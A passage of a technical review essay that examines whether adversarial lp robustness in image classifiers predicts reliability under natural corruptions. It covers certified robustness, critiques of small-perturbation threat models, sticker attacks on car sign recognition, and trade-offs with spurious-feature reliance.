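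Even for changes inside the ball, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. An adversarial accuracy of 46%, for example, guarantees only that the error rate under mild sensor noise is at most 54%, and the actual rate could be far lower. A developer who needs to show an error rate below 1% would learn more by adding the noise to test inputs and counting the errors.

### How far certificates reach in 2026

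Two families of methods lead for l2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026): networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. If a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, the answer can't change within an l2 radius of

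R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the half-space distance again, with 1 − p in place of the error rate. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, while the noise has a typical length of 27.7 on CIFAR-10. The votes are therefore much stronger evidence for a claim about random noise than the certificate computed from them.

Estimating the share p requires sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and certification takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per image.

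Lipschitz networks need only one pass per image. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra synthetic images, classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). Even the larger radius is just below the average distance between a clean image and the same image under the lightest defocus blur, the smallest of the 75 corruptions.

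Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1. The first classified 57.0% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 41.2%. The second classified 41.0% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%, so the bound for the larger radius allows errors on up to 77.6% of images.

A fixed l2 radius also allows less change per pixel as images get larger. A 224-by-224-pixel image, a usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 colour values. Rounding a camera's continuous signal to 256 levels is alone enough to move such an image by about 0.44, which is three times the smaller ImageNet radius but well within the larger one.

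Smoothing can certify larger changes on small images. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which tested an unusual type of network, reports an average certified l2 radius of 1.18 for its best CIFAR-10 model. An l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every change within the l∞ budget of 8/255. By the same conversion, a radius of 1.18 covers changes of up to about 5 steps per colour value, and a radius of 0.42 covers about 2.

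*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, which is large enough to cover any single dead pixel. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The new method treats the network as linear near each image instead of relying on sampled votes alone, so its radii depend on how accurate that approximation is.

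Many modern vision systems are transformers, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design.

### Why a larger budget does not help

A ball large enough to contain fog and frost would also contain images with different correct labels, so enlarging ε does not solve the problem. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a speed limit sign, for example, turning a dozen white pixels black might change a 30 to an 80. Each pixel has three colour values, so the l2 distance is √36, or 6. The lightest frost in CIFAR-10-C is at an average distance of 6.86. A ball large enough for that frost would therefore contain the altered sign, and a model that passed the test would have to read the 80 as a 30.

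An l∞ budget of 0.5 makes the test uninformative, because every possible image is then within that distance of the same uniform grey square. A model can give that square only one label, so its adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the problem with images made using perturbation budgets much larger than those used in training. When an attack pushed an ordinary ImageNet network towards the answer "dog", the result looked like a noisy version of the original photograph. With adversarially trained networks, the attack produced recognisable features of a dog. A person might well call the result a dog, but the test would still count that answer as an error.

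*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) discusses a definition that avoids this by comparing the model's answer on each altered image with the correct label for that image. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has zero adversarial risk at any attack budget. But the tester needs the correct label for every image the attack might produce, and most of those images are unlabeled.

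The problem is therefore the shape of the set as well as its size. An l2 ball does not distinguish frost from a changed digit if both changes have the same l2 norm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that each choice of set guarantees robustness to only a narrow type of change, and that most common corruptions still lack the mathematical description needed to build the right set.

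## The view that small-perturbation tests do not stand for real conditions

Small lp perturbations may represent real attacks as poorly as they represent natural corruptions such as frost. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at more than fifty papers that propose defences against small perturbations, and couldn't find a convincing case where a real attacker would face the limits those papers assume. Most of their criticism concerns security, but their arguments about stop signs and ordinary test error apply equally to a car that no one attacks.

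### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an original input. They sort attackers by action space, the set of inputs an attacker can use and still get what they want.

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, altered so that people can't tell it from the original | None found |
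| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, altered in any way that keeps what it shows | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Getting a banned person past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

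A pirate who streams a boxing match can alter the video a lot, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. A spammer can create an image from scratch, so the image has no original to stay close to.

In nearly all papers on small perturbations, the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in some lp norm. This setup most closely matches the first row of the table, which has no example. Subtlety helps some attackers by giving them deniability or more time before anyone notices, but they would switch to a cruder change if the subtle one failed.

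The lp norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any lp norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the norm ball as a threat model, not a full theory of which images look alike.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that the papers offer. In one, a bank's software reads too large an amount on an altered cheque, but a teller who looked at the image would reverse the payment. In another, traffic cameras misread a number plate. Since people may review the photographs, a driver would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to everyone. At a checkpoint with guards, a good prosthetic disguise works better than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

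One test of whether lp robustness carries over to a more realistic attacker used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists l∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attacker could change only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The attacker could also fool the network by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. The network appears to resist small changes by applying a threshold to each pixel, which would explain why this second attack worked, because a bright line crosses the threshold.

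### The stop sign

The most common scenario in these papers is a stop sign with a subtle pattern that makes self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could more easily cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle. Designing a subtle pattern, unlike these methods, takes knowledge of machine learning, and the pattern may fail on a car whose network the attacker has never seen.

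Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors sometimes miss even intact signs. A car therefore needs a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails for any reason. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on ordinary stop signs.

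Tests on commercial cars have since supported part of this argument. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks on four car models sold in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They designed the stickers on publicly available networks because carmakers keep their own networks secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and design network, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, so some cars are vulnerable. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. These stickers are plainly visible, and a subtle pattern would probably do worse.

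One likely reason for the low success rate is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a sticker must hide the sign the whole time it is detectable. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure to at most 6.6%, even with full knowledge of the network. The same memory makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because one false detection is enough. Presumably it affects natural errors in the same way, helping when glare briefly hides a sign and doing harm when the system briefly misreads a shirt as a speed limit sign. An error rate on single images therefore doesn't translate directly into a failure rate for the car.

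Missing traffic signals can cause problems for self-driving cars even when nobody is attacking them. A power failure darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, and Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, although they sometimes requested confirmation first. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some froze and caused traffic jams. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall that the company issued in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. These seem to be mainly failures to decide what to do, so they don't tell us whether lp tests predict a classifier's accuracy in fog.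 But they show that a car needs a safe response to situations that can't be described by a limit on pixel changes.

### The test set attack

The simplest way to attack a classifier is to give it an unaltered image and hope that it makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It succeeds as often as the model errs on ordinary test images. If the error rate is e and the attacker can try k different images, the chance of at least one success is

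1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

which for an error rate of 10% is already 65% after ten tries. People were doing something like this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences increase the error rate on ordinary test images. Every such defence makes the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images, more likely to succeed. This attack succeeds 59% of the time against the ImageNet network that Hu and colleagues trained for an l2 radius of 1.

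When there is no attacker, the success rate of the test set attack is the ordinary error rate. A defence that raises this rate makes the model less reliable on images like those in the test set, no matter how well the model resists small perturbations.

### How common attackers must be for a defence to pay

A defence of this kind can still be worthwhile if attackers are common enough. Suppose they are behind a share p of all inputs. A model with accuracy C on clean inputs and A under attack is then right with frequency

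(1 − p) · C + p · A

Now let a defence lower C by c and raise A by a. It gains p · a on the attacked inputs and loses (1 − p) · c on the others. The gain is larger than the loss only if

p > c / (c + a)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of this trade-off from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It compares an undefended ImageNet network with two defended ones. M-PGD is adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty if the network's raw scores for a clean image differ from its scores for the attacked version. ALP is a better choice than the undefended network if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time, so it loses one point of clean accuracy for about every 13 it gains under attack. Kannan and colleagues report accuracies under attack of 0.7% for the undefended network and 27.9% for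 ALP, which would put ALP's loss on clean images at about 2 points.

M-PGD is not the best choice at any attacker rate, even though it is more accurate than ALP on clean images and more accurate than the undefended network under attack. It raised accuracy under attack by only 3.2 points, to 3.9%. ALP and the undefended network have equal overall accuracy when 7.1% of inputs come from attackers. At that rate, a gain of 3.2 points under attack makes up for a loss of at most about a quarter of a point on clean images, and M-PGD lost more than that.

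The formula counts all errors equally. If an error under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, ALP's break-even rate would fall from 7.1% to about 0.8%.

The 7.1% also depends on the strength of the attack, which ran for only 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD against the published ALP network with the same budget, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the defence gives no gain under attack, a is zero and the break-even rate is 100%, so the defence would never give a net benefit. (Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the original results came from different networks, which had not been released.) The undefended network's accuracy was already close to zero, so a weak attack could only overstate the defence's gain and make its break-even rate look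 too low.

For a car, C should be the accuracy over its whole operational profile, including fog and snow. If adversarial training raised that accuracy, c would be negative and the defence would be worthwhile even without attackers. Whether training does this must be measured, because the threat model alone doesn't determine it.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, disagrees with his four co-authors about what makes a model easy to attack. They expect a classifier to be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow argues that this volume is usually irrelevant. In his view, attackers care whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated reliably, and whether the same input fools many models, since that lets them attack systems they can't inspect.

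Goodfellow's example is FGSM, the single-step attack. For a given model and perturbation budget, it turns each image into one particular altered image. The set of these altered images has zero volume, so random noise would never produce one, but most undefended networks misclassify them with very high probability.

On the concentric-spheres task, an attack reliably found errors even in a model with an error rate below one in 100 million. Someone using that model on ordinary points from the spheres would almost never see it fail.

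Goodfellow adds that the usual test sets don't necessarily reflect the conditions in which people use a model. Developers should estimate those conditions, including how often attackers appear, which is usually somewhere between never and always. The possibility of an attack is a good reason for security engineers to worry about rare errors, but it doesn't make adversarial accuracy a measure of ordinary reliability. Goodfellow agrees that in traditional supervised learning the frequency of errors matters most.

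### Reasons other than security

Goodfellow helped introduce the lp test in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score. Testing a model on new images normally requires people to label them. But if a change is small enough, the altered image keeps the original's label, so a computer can generate and score new test images by itself. Goodfellow and co-authors hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best methods essentially optimised the lp score directly, and Gilmer and colleagues report that these methods did not seem to generalise to other threat models.

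Kannan and colleagues themselves describe the norm-bounded attack as a simplified task that suits benchmarking, and they give several reasons for wanting robust models. One is model-based optimisation, in which a computer searches for the input that a model rates highest and may exploit the model's errors. Another is the hope of better understanding how to guarantee performance under distribution shift, though an adversarial accuracy score does not provide that guarantee.

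Small perturbations are also useful in neuroscience. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares networks used to model the brain's response to images. Sensitivity to small perturbations was a sharper test of these networks than accuracy in predicting brain activity. Very small changes to an image shifted the predictions of ordinary networks steeply, while those of adversarially trained networks were more stable. For comparing the networks, it doesn't matter whether any attacker or weather condition would produce such changes.

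### The dispute since 2025

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticises robustness methods for relying on "narrow and artificial threat models". It contrasts the lp-bounded attacks common in computer vision with disturbances that occur in practice, such as rain, fog and objects that people have altered. The participants wanted guarantees that extend to threats that were not in a model's training.

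*Auto-ART* (2026) objects to scores based on a single norm because real attackers combine spatial changes, changes of meaning and compression. It introduces software that tests robustness to several kinds of change and reports the worst result. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts the lp threat model as a natural starting point but criticises it for treating all directions and all images alike. The paper also notes that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, has levelled off.

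Certificates have the same limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the usual lp guarantees are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of an image. A certificate also can't show that nobody has tampered with the image, because a system can certify a wrong answer.

Recent defenders of lp research make modest claims for it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe lp limits as "tractable but incomplete". They value these limits because different groups can reproduce and compare the results, and they think such research is mainly for long-term understanding rather than protecting particular systems. They concede that a defence with a good lp score may fail under a simple colour change, bad weather or a sticker.

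Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, cite the lp problem as an example of the well-defined questions that a science needs. The problem remains unsolved after a decade, and they argue that a field that can't make progress on such narrow problems has little hope of solving broader ones. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they want papers to state explicitly whether their aim is to study real security weaknesses or to gain scientific understanding.

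Rando and colleagues also call resistance to lp-bounded changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. This is right for an attacker who can alter pixels freely, because that attacker can also make small changes. But such resistance isn't necessary for robustness to ordinary noise, since experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that a network can fail the lp test on most images and still be reliable in random noise of a similar size.

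## The view that the two kinds of robustness conflict

Adversarial training may make a model less robust to natural shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it can make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the background of a photograph. The trained model withstands small adversarial changes better, but it fails more often when an object appears against an unusual background. This conflicts with earlier work, which mostly attributed adversarial errors to spurious features and so implied that fixing the errors would make models rely less on those features.

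### A linear model under attack

Moayeri and colleagues start with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of features X. The features are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ, and the true rule is

Y = ⟨θ₀, X⟩ + W

where W is normal noise with standard deviation σ_w, and θ₀ gives weight only to the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information to them. With enough data, ordinary training finds θ₀ and ignores the spurious features.

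Now let an attacker add a change δ to the features, with an lp norm of at most ε. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average worst squared error, which has a closed form:

1. The attack changes the prediction by ⟨θ, δ⟩. The largest change it can make is ε‖θ‖*, where ‖θ‖* is the dual norm of the weights (the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1).
2. The attacker can push the prediction up or down, and picks whichever direction adds to the existing error. The worst squared error is therefore (|Y − ⟨θ, X⟩| + ε‖θ‖*)².
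3. Without an attack, the error is normal with mean zero and variance s² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ₀) + σ_w². Its average absolute size is √(2/π) · s, or about 0.8 s.
4. Expanding the square and averaging gives

L(θ) = s² + 2√(2/π) · s · ε‖θ‖* + ε²‖θ‖*²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two penalise large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure their size. The penalty depends on the l2 norm of the weights for an l2 attack, on their l1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) for an l∞ attack, and on the largest absolute weight for an l1 attack.

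### Why the spurious feature becomes useful

Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on one core feature. Moving half of that weight to a spurious feature reduces the l2 norm of the weights from 1 to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, but leaves the l1 norm at 1. Splitting the weight therefore weakens an l2 attack by almost a third but does not weaken an l∞ attack.

The split also reduces accuracy somewhat, so whether it helps overall depends on the parameter values. In the example below, both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, σ_w is 0.1 and the budget is 0.5.

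| Weights (core, spurious) | Ordinary loss | Loss under l2 attack | Loss under l∞ attack | Ordinary loss if the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

A developer who trains against l2 attacks would prefer the second model. Its ordinary loss is also small, so there would be little reason for concern after a standard test. But if the two features stop going together, its loss rises about fifteenfold, while the first model's loss doesn't change.

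Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game. If the model relies only on core features, the attacker uses the whole budget on them, which leaves the spurious features intact and more useful to the model. If the model relies on both, an l2 attacker must divide the budget between them, but an l∞ attacker can change both up to the limit because the l∞ norm restricts only the largest change.

The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale than the core one. If the spurious feature in the example were three times as large, a weight of 0.17 would have the same effect as 0.5. The l1 norm of the split weights would then be 0.67, and the loss under the l∞ attack would be 0.25, lower than the core-only model's. With just two features, using the spurious one lowers the loss under attack once its scale is more than 1/correlation times that of the core feature, here about 1.05 times. In a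 photograph, an attack of a few steps per colour value might obscure the markings that separate two birds, but it can't change a forest background into a lake.

Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the budget for l1 and l2 attacks. For l∞ attacks, the model did not use these features until the researchers scaled them up. When they randomly disturbed the correlations, performance consistently fell more for models trained on all the features than for models trained only on the core ones.

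The theory assumes unlimited data and separate inputs for core and spurious features. The second assumption fits backgrounds, which occupy their own pixels, better than an object's colour, which shares pixels with its shape.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with two norms and five budgets per norm, plus a normally trained version of each design. The l2 budgets ran from 0.25 to 5 and the l∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, and any comparison under shift has to allow for this. ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 56.1% at the largest l2 budget and to 54.5% at the largest l∞ budget.

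Moayeri and colleagues first compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise, blur and digital effects (the figures exclude weather) was a roughly constant fraction of standard accuracy across all the networks. On ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks, so they lost more accuracy than their lower standard accuracy seemed to explain. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious features. An object still matches its background after noise or blur is added to the image, whereas a kettle on a bed breaks the usual pairing.

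This comparison is suggestive but not decisive. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which alters how the object looks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The ratio also corrects only roughly for standard accuracy, because it can fall as models move along the trend for ordinary models, with no change in effective robustness. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem with the ratio by comparing networks with the trend itself, on ObjectNet and other shifts.

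Four other tests look at backgrounds or other non-core regions directly. The first uses RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with an outline of each object, which Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. The tester adds noise to the background only and measures accuracy (a_b), then does the same for the object, or foreground (a_f). With ā for the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

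RFS = (a_b − a_f) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, its average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and its RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A low score means that the network depends relatively heavily on the background.

In that earlier study, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, even though every network classified more than 90% of clean RIVAL10 images correctly. These ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey, so the result doesn't depend only on how networks handle noise.

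The second test is similar but covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) introduced its dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. For each class, they took the five features of an adversarially trained network that best predicted it, and paid people to judge whether each feature was part of the object. These people judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious. Adding noise inside and outside the core regions then gives relative core sensitivity, calculated like RFS. Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, a modest drop compared with the difference between convolutional networks, which averaged 0.41, and transformers, which averaged 0.23.

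ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (2020), pastes objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, and the other takes it from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Waterbirds also pastes land birds and water birds onto new backgrounds. The bird is in its usual habitat in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. For this test, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer.

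| Test | Ten networks trained against l2 attacks | Ten networks trained against l∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Relative foreground sensitivity fell as the budget grew | Relative foreground sensitivity fell |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative core sensitivity fell as the budget grew | No consistent fall |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 had a larger background gap than normal networks | 5 had a larger gap |
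| Waterbirds | 10 had a larger gap between usual and wrong habitats | 6 had a larger gap |

The effect has the same direction in all the l2 results, and it can be large. The ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the normal ResNet-50. Five other network designs showed the same pattern with an l2 budget of 3.

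On ImageNet-9, the result of five out of ten for l∞ training is about what one would expect if the training made no difference. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that results vary across datasets because the spurious features differ in scale. RIVAL10 has ten very different classes, so a background has to change a lot before a model associates it with the wrong class. Salient ImageNet-1M has 1,000 classes, so a smaller change is enough, which would make its spurious features easier to attack. This fits the theory, but they didn't measure the scales, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

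### Adversarial accuracy that depends on a spurious feature

A spurious feature can also raise a model's adversarial accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green by adding 0.25 to one colour channel. In the most biased version, 95% of the images in five classes were reddish and 95% of those in the other five were greenish. They trained networks normally on versions with different degrees of bias and attacked them on test images with the same bias. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the bias. The accuracy advantage of the most biased version over the unbiased one was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

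The size of the tint helps explain this. The tint is a change of 0.25, or about 64/255, so an attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255 can weaken it but not remove it. The network can still use the tint to narrow its choice to five classes, even when the attack has obscured the object.

This is a problem for anyone citing adversarial accuracy in a claim about natural shift. The tint raises the score when the test images keep it and causes errors when they don't. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found a similar dependence on the test images for ordinary networks that recognise some classes from a small set of spatial frequencies, mostly corresponding to textures. These networks could do well on shifted images that kept the textures, but their reliance on texture made them less accurate on drawings and other renditions.

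### Texture, where adversarial training helps

Texture is often a spurious feature too, and adversarial training makes networks rely on it less. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 25% matched the shape for normally trained networks, compared with about 67% for networks trained against l2 attacks.

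The difference carried over to images with little or no texture. Among images that both versions of ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the normal network recognised 4% from a silhouette and the adversarially trained one 22%. When the researchers cut the images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps much of the texture, the adversarially trained network recognised 34% and the normal one 58%. According to *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (2023), l∞ training generally shifts the balance between shape and texture in a similar way.

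Adversarial training seems to move networks away from texture and, at least with l2 attacks, towards backgrounds. These findings are compatible if adversarial training selects features by how hard they are to disrupt with a small change. Fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, while a background covers much of the image. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports this idea in a toy model that had to store many features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the features that were easy to disrupt, even when a normally trained model had room to keep them all. This process does not specifically favour core features.

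Training against l∞ attacks may also make a network more fragile in ordinary use without making it rely more on the background. An l1 penalty on the weights tends to concentrate them on a few inputs, and *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes a similar effect in deep networks. After l∞ training, a few pixels have an outsized influence on the answer, and the network performs worse when something covers part of the image.

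### When l∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, accept that the conflict exists but find conditions under which l∞ perturbations have the opposite effect. Their model has to choose between two labels. A core feature varies around +μ₁ for one label and −μ₁ for the other. A spurious feature varies around +μ₂ and −μ₂, and matches the label in a share ζ of the training data. When ζ is 0.5, the spurious feature is useless, and as ζ approaches 1 it becomes almost as informative as a core feature. The separability of a feature is

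m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where Σ is here the covariance of the feature around its mean. For a feature with a single dimension, m is the squared ratio of μ to the standard deviation.

In the regression setting, the core features already contain all the available information about Y, so ordinary training puts no weight on spurious features and adversarial training can only increase reliance on them. Here the core feature is noisy and its values for the two labels overlap, so ordinary training uses the spurious feature as extra evidence, and adversarial training can reduce that reliance. This difference might also explain why l∞ training on a wider version of ResNet-50 sometimes made the network rely on spurious features less than normal training did, a result that Moayeri and colleagues could not explain.

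Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang, Pan and Wang simplify it to two stages:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the clean data.
2. Use that classifier to compute one perturbation for each training example, then find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data.

They compare the two classifiers on balanced data, with ζ = 0.5. Under l2 perturbations, the second classifier is generally no better or worse than the first. Under l∞ perturbations, it does better than the first when the bias is moderate, over a broad range of separabilities. It can also do better under strong bias if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. If the bias is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, the second classifier can do worse than the first under either norm.

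A rough calculation shows why. An l∞ attack with budget ε moves each feature by ε towards the wrong label. The core feature's mean, measured in the direction of the right label, falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε. The spurious feature points to the right label in only some examples, so its mean in that direction starts at (2ζ − 1)μ₂, and the attack lowers this by ε as well. The feature that loses the larger share of its mean becomes less useful relative to the other. The table gives three invented cases, with standard deviations of 1 and ε = 0.1. The last column comes from solving the two-stage model exactly.

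| ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Lean lost by core feature | Lean lost by spurious feature | Spurious weight divided by core weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7% | 17% | 0.13, then 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 5% | 11% | 0.35, then 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 6% | 0.89, then 1.26 |

An l2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. In the first case, the attack mostly changes the core feature, and the ratio of the weights rises from 0.13 to 0.14.

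Wang, Pan and Wang also ran standard adversarial training, with a new perturbation at every step, and saw the same overall patterns. But all their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, generated to match the theory. The results show that a conflict isn't inevitable, but not how often l∞ training would reduce reliance on spurious features in deep networks trained on photographs.

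### Whether anyone can check the conditions

The sign of the effect depends on the attack's norm, the strength of the bias, and how the spurious feature compares with the core one. The norm is easy to check because the developer chooses it. The strength of the bias is known in Waterbirds, whose makers set it at 95%. In a dataset like ImageNet, where nobody designed the backgrounds, someone has to identify the spurious feature and label the images for it before counting how often it appears with each class.

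Comparing features is the hardest part. Wang, Pan and Wang say that separability is difficult to evaluate or adjust in real data, which is why they used artificial data. Separability also differs from the scale that matters in the regression model. Multiplying a feature by three triples both its mean and its standard deviation, so m stays the same, but an l∞ attack of a given size now affects the feature less. In their charts the standard deviation is fixed at 1, so separability and scale rise together and the charts can't show which is responsible.

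A real dataset also contains many spurious features, and the effect could differ in sign between them, as it seems to for texture and background. The effect also depends on the details of the training method. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* reports that one newer group of methods, which also trains on images altered to make the network more confident, leads networks to overfit to backgrounds.

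Instead of checking whether the theoretical conditions hold, a developer can train the same network with and without adversarial training and compare the two on images with swapped backgrounds, as in ImageNet-9. This comparison covers only the feature that the tester varies, in this case the background.

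## Whether adversarial training helps against noise, blur and weather

The four views lead to different expectations about how an adversarially trained network handles noise, blur and weather. If adversarial errors and errors in noise have the same cause, adversarial training should at least help with noise. The worst-case bound gives no guarantee here, because almost all common corruptions move an image further than the budget allows. Researchers have tested this repeatedly on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with conflicting results. Some found higher accuracy after adversarial training, and others found losses of ten points. They used different training budgets, datasets and ways of averaging, and each of these can change whether the training helps or hurts.

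### Gains on CIFAR-10, losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained using an l∞ budget of 8/255. Averaged over 15 corruptions, accuracy was 76.3% for the ordinary network and 80.9% for the adversarially trained one. That average combines large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others, as the selection below shows.

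| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% |
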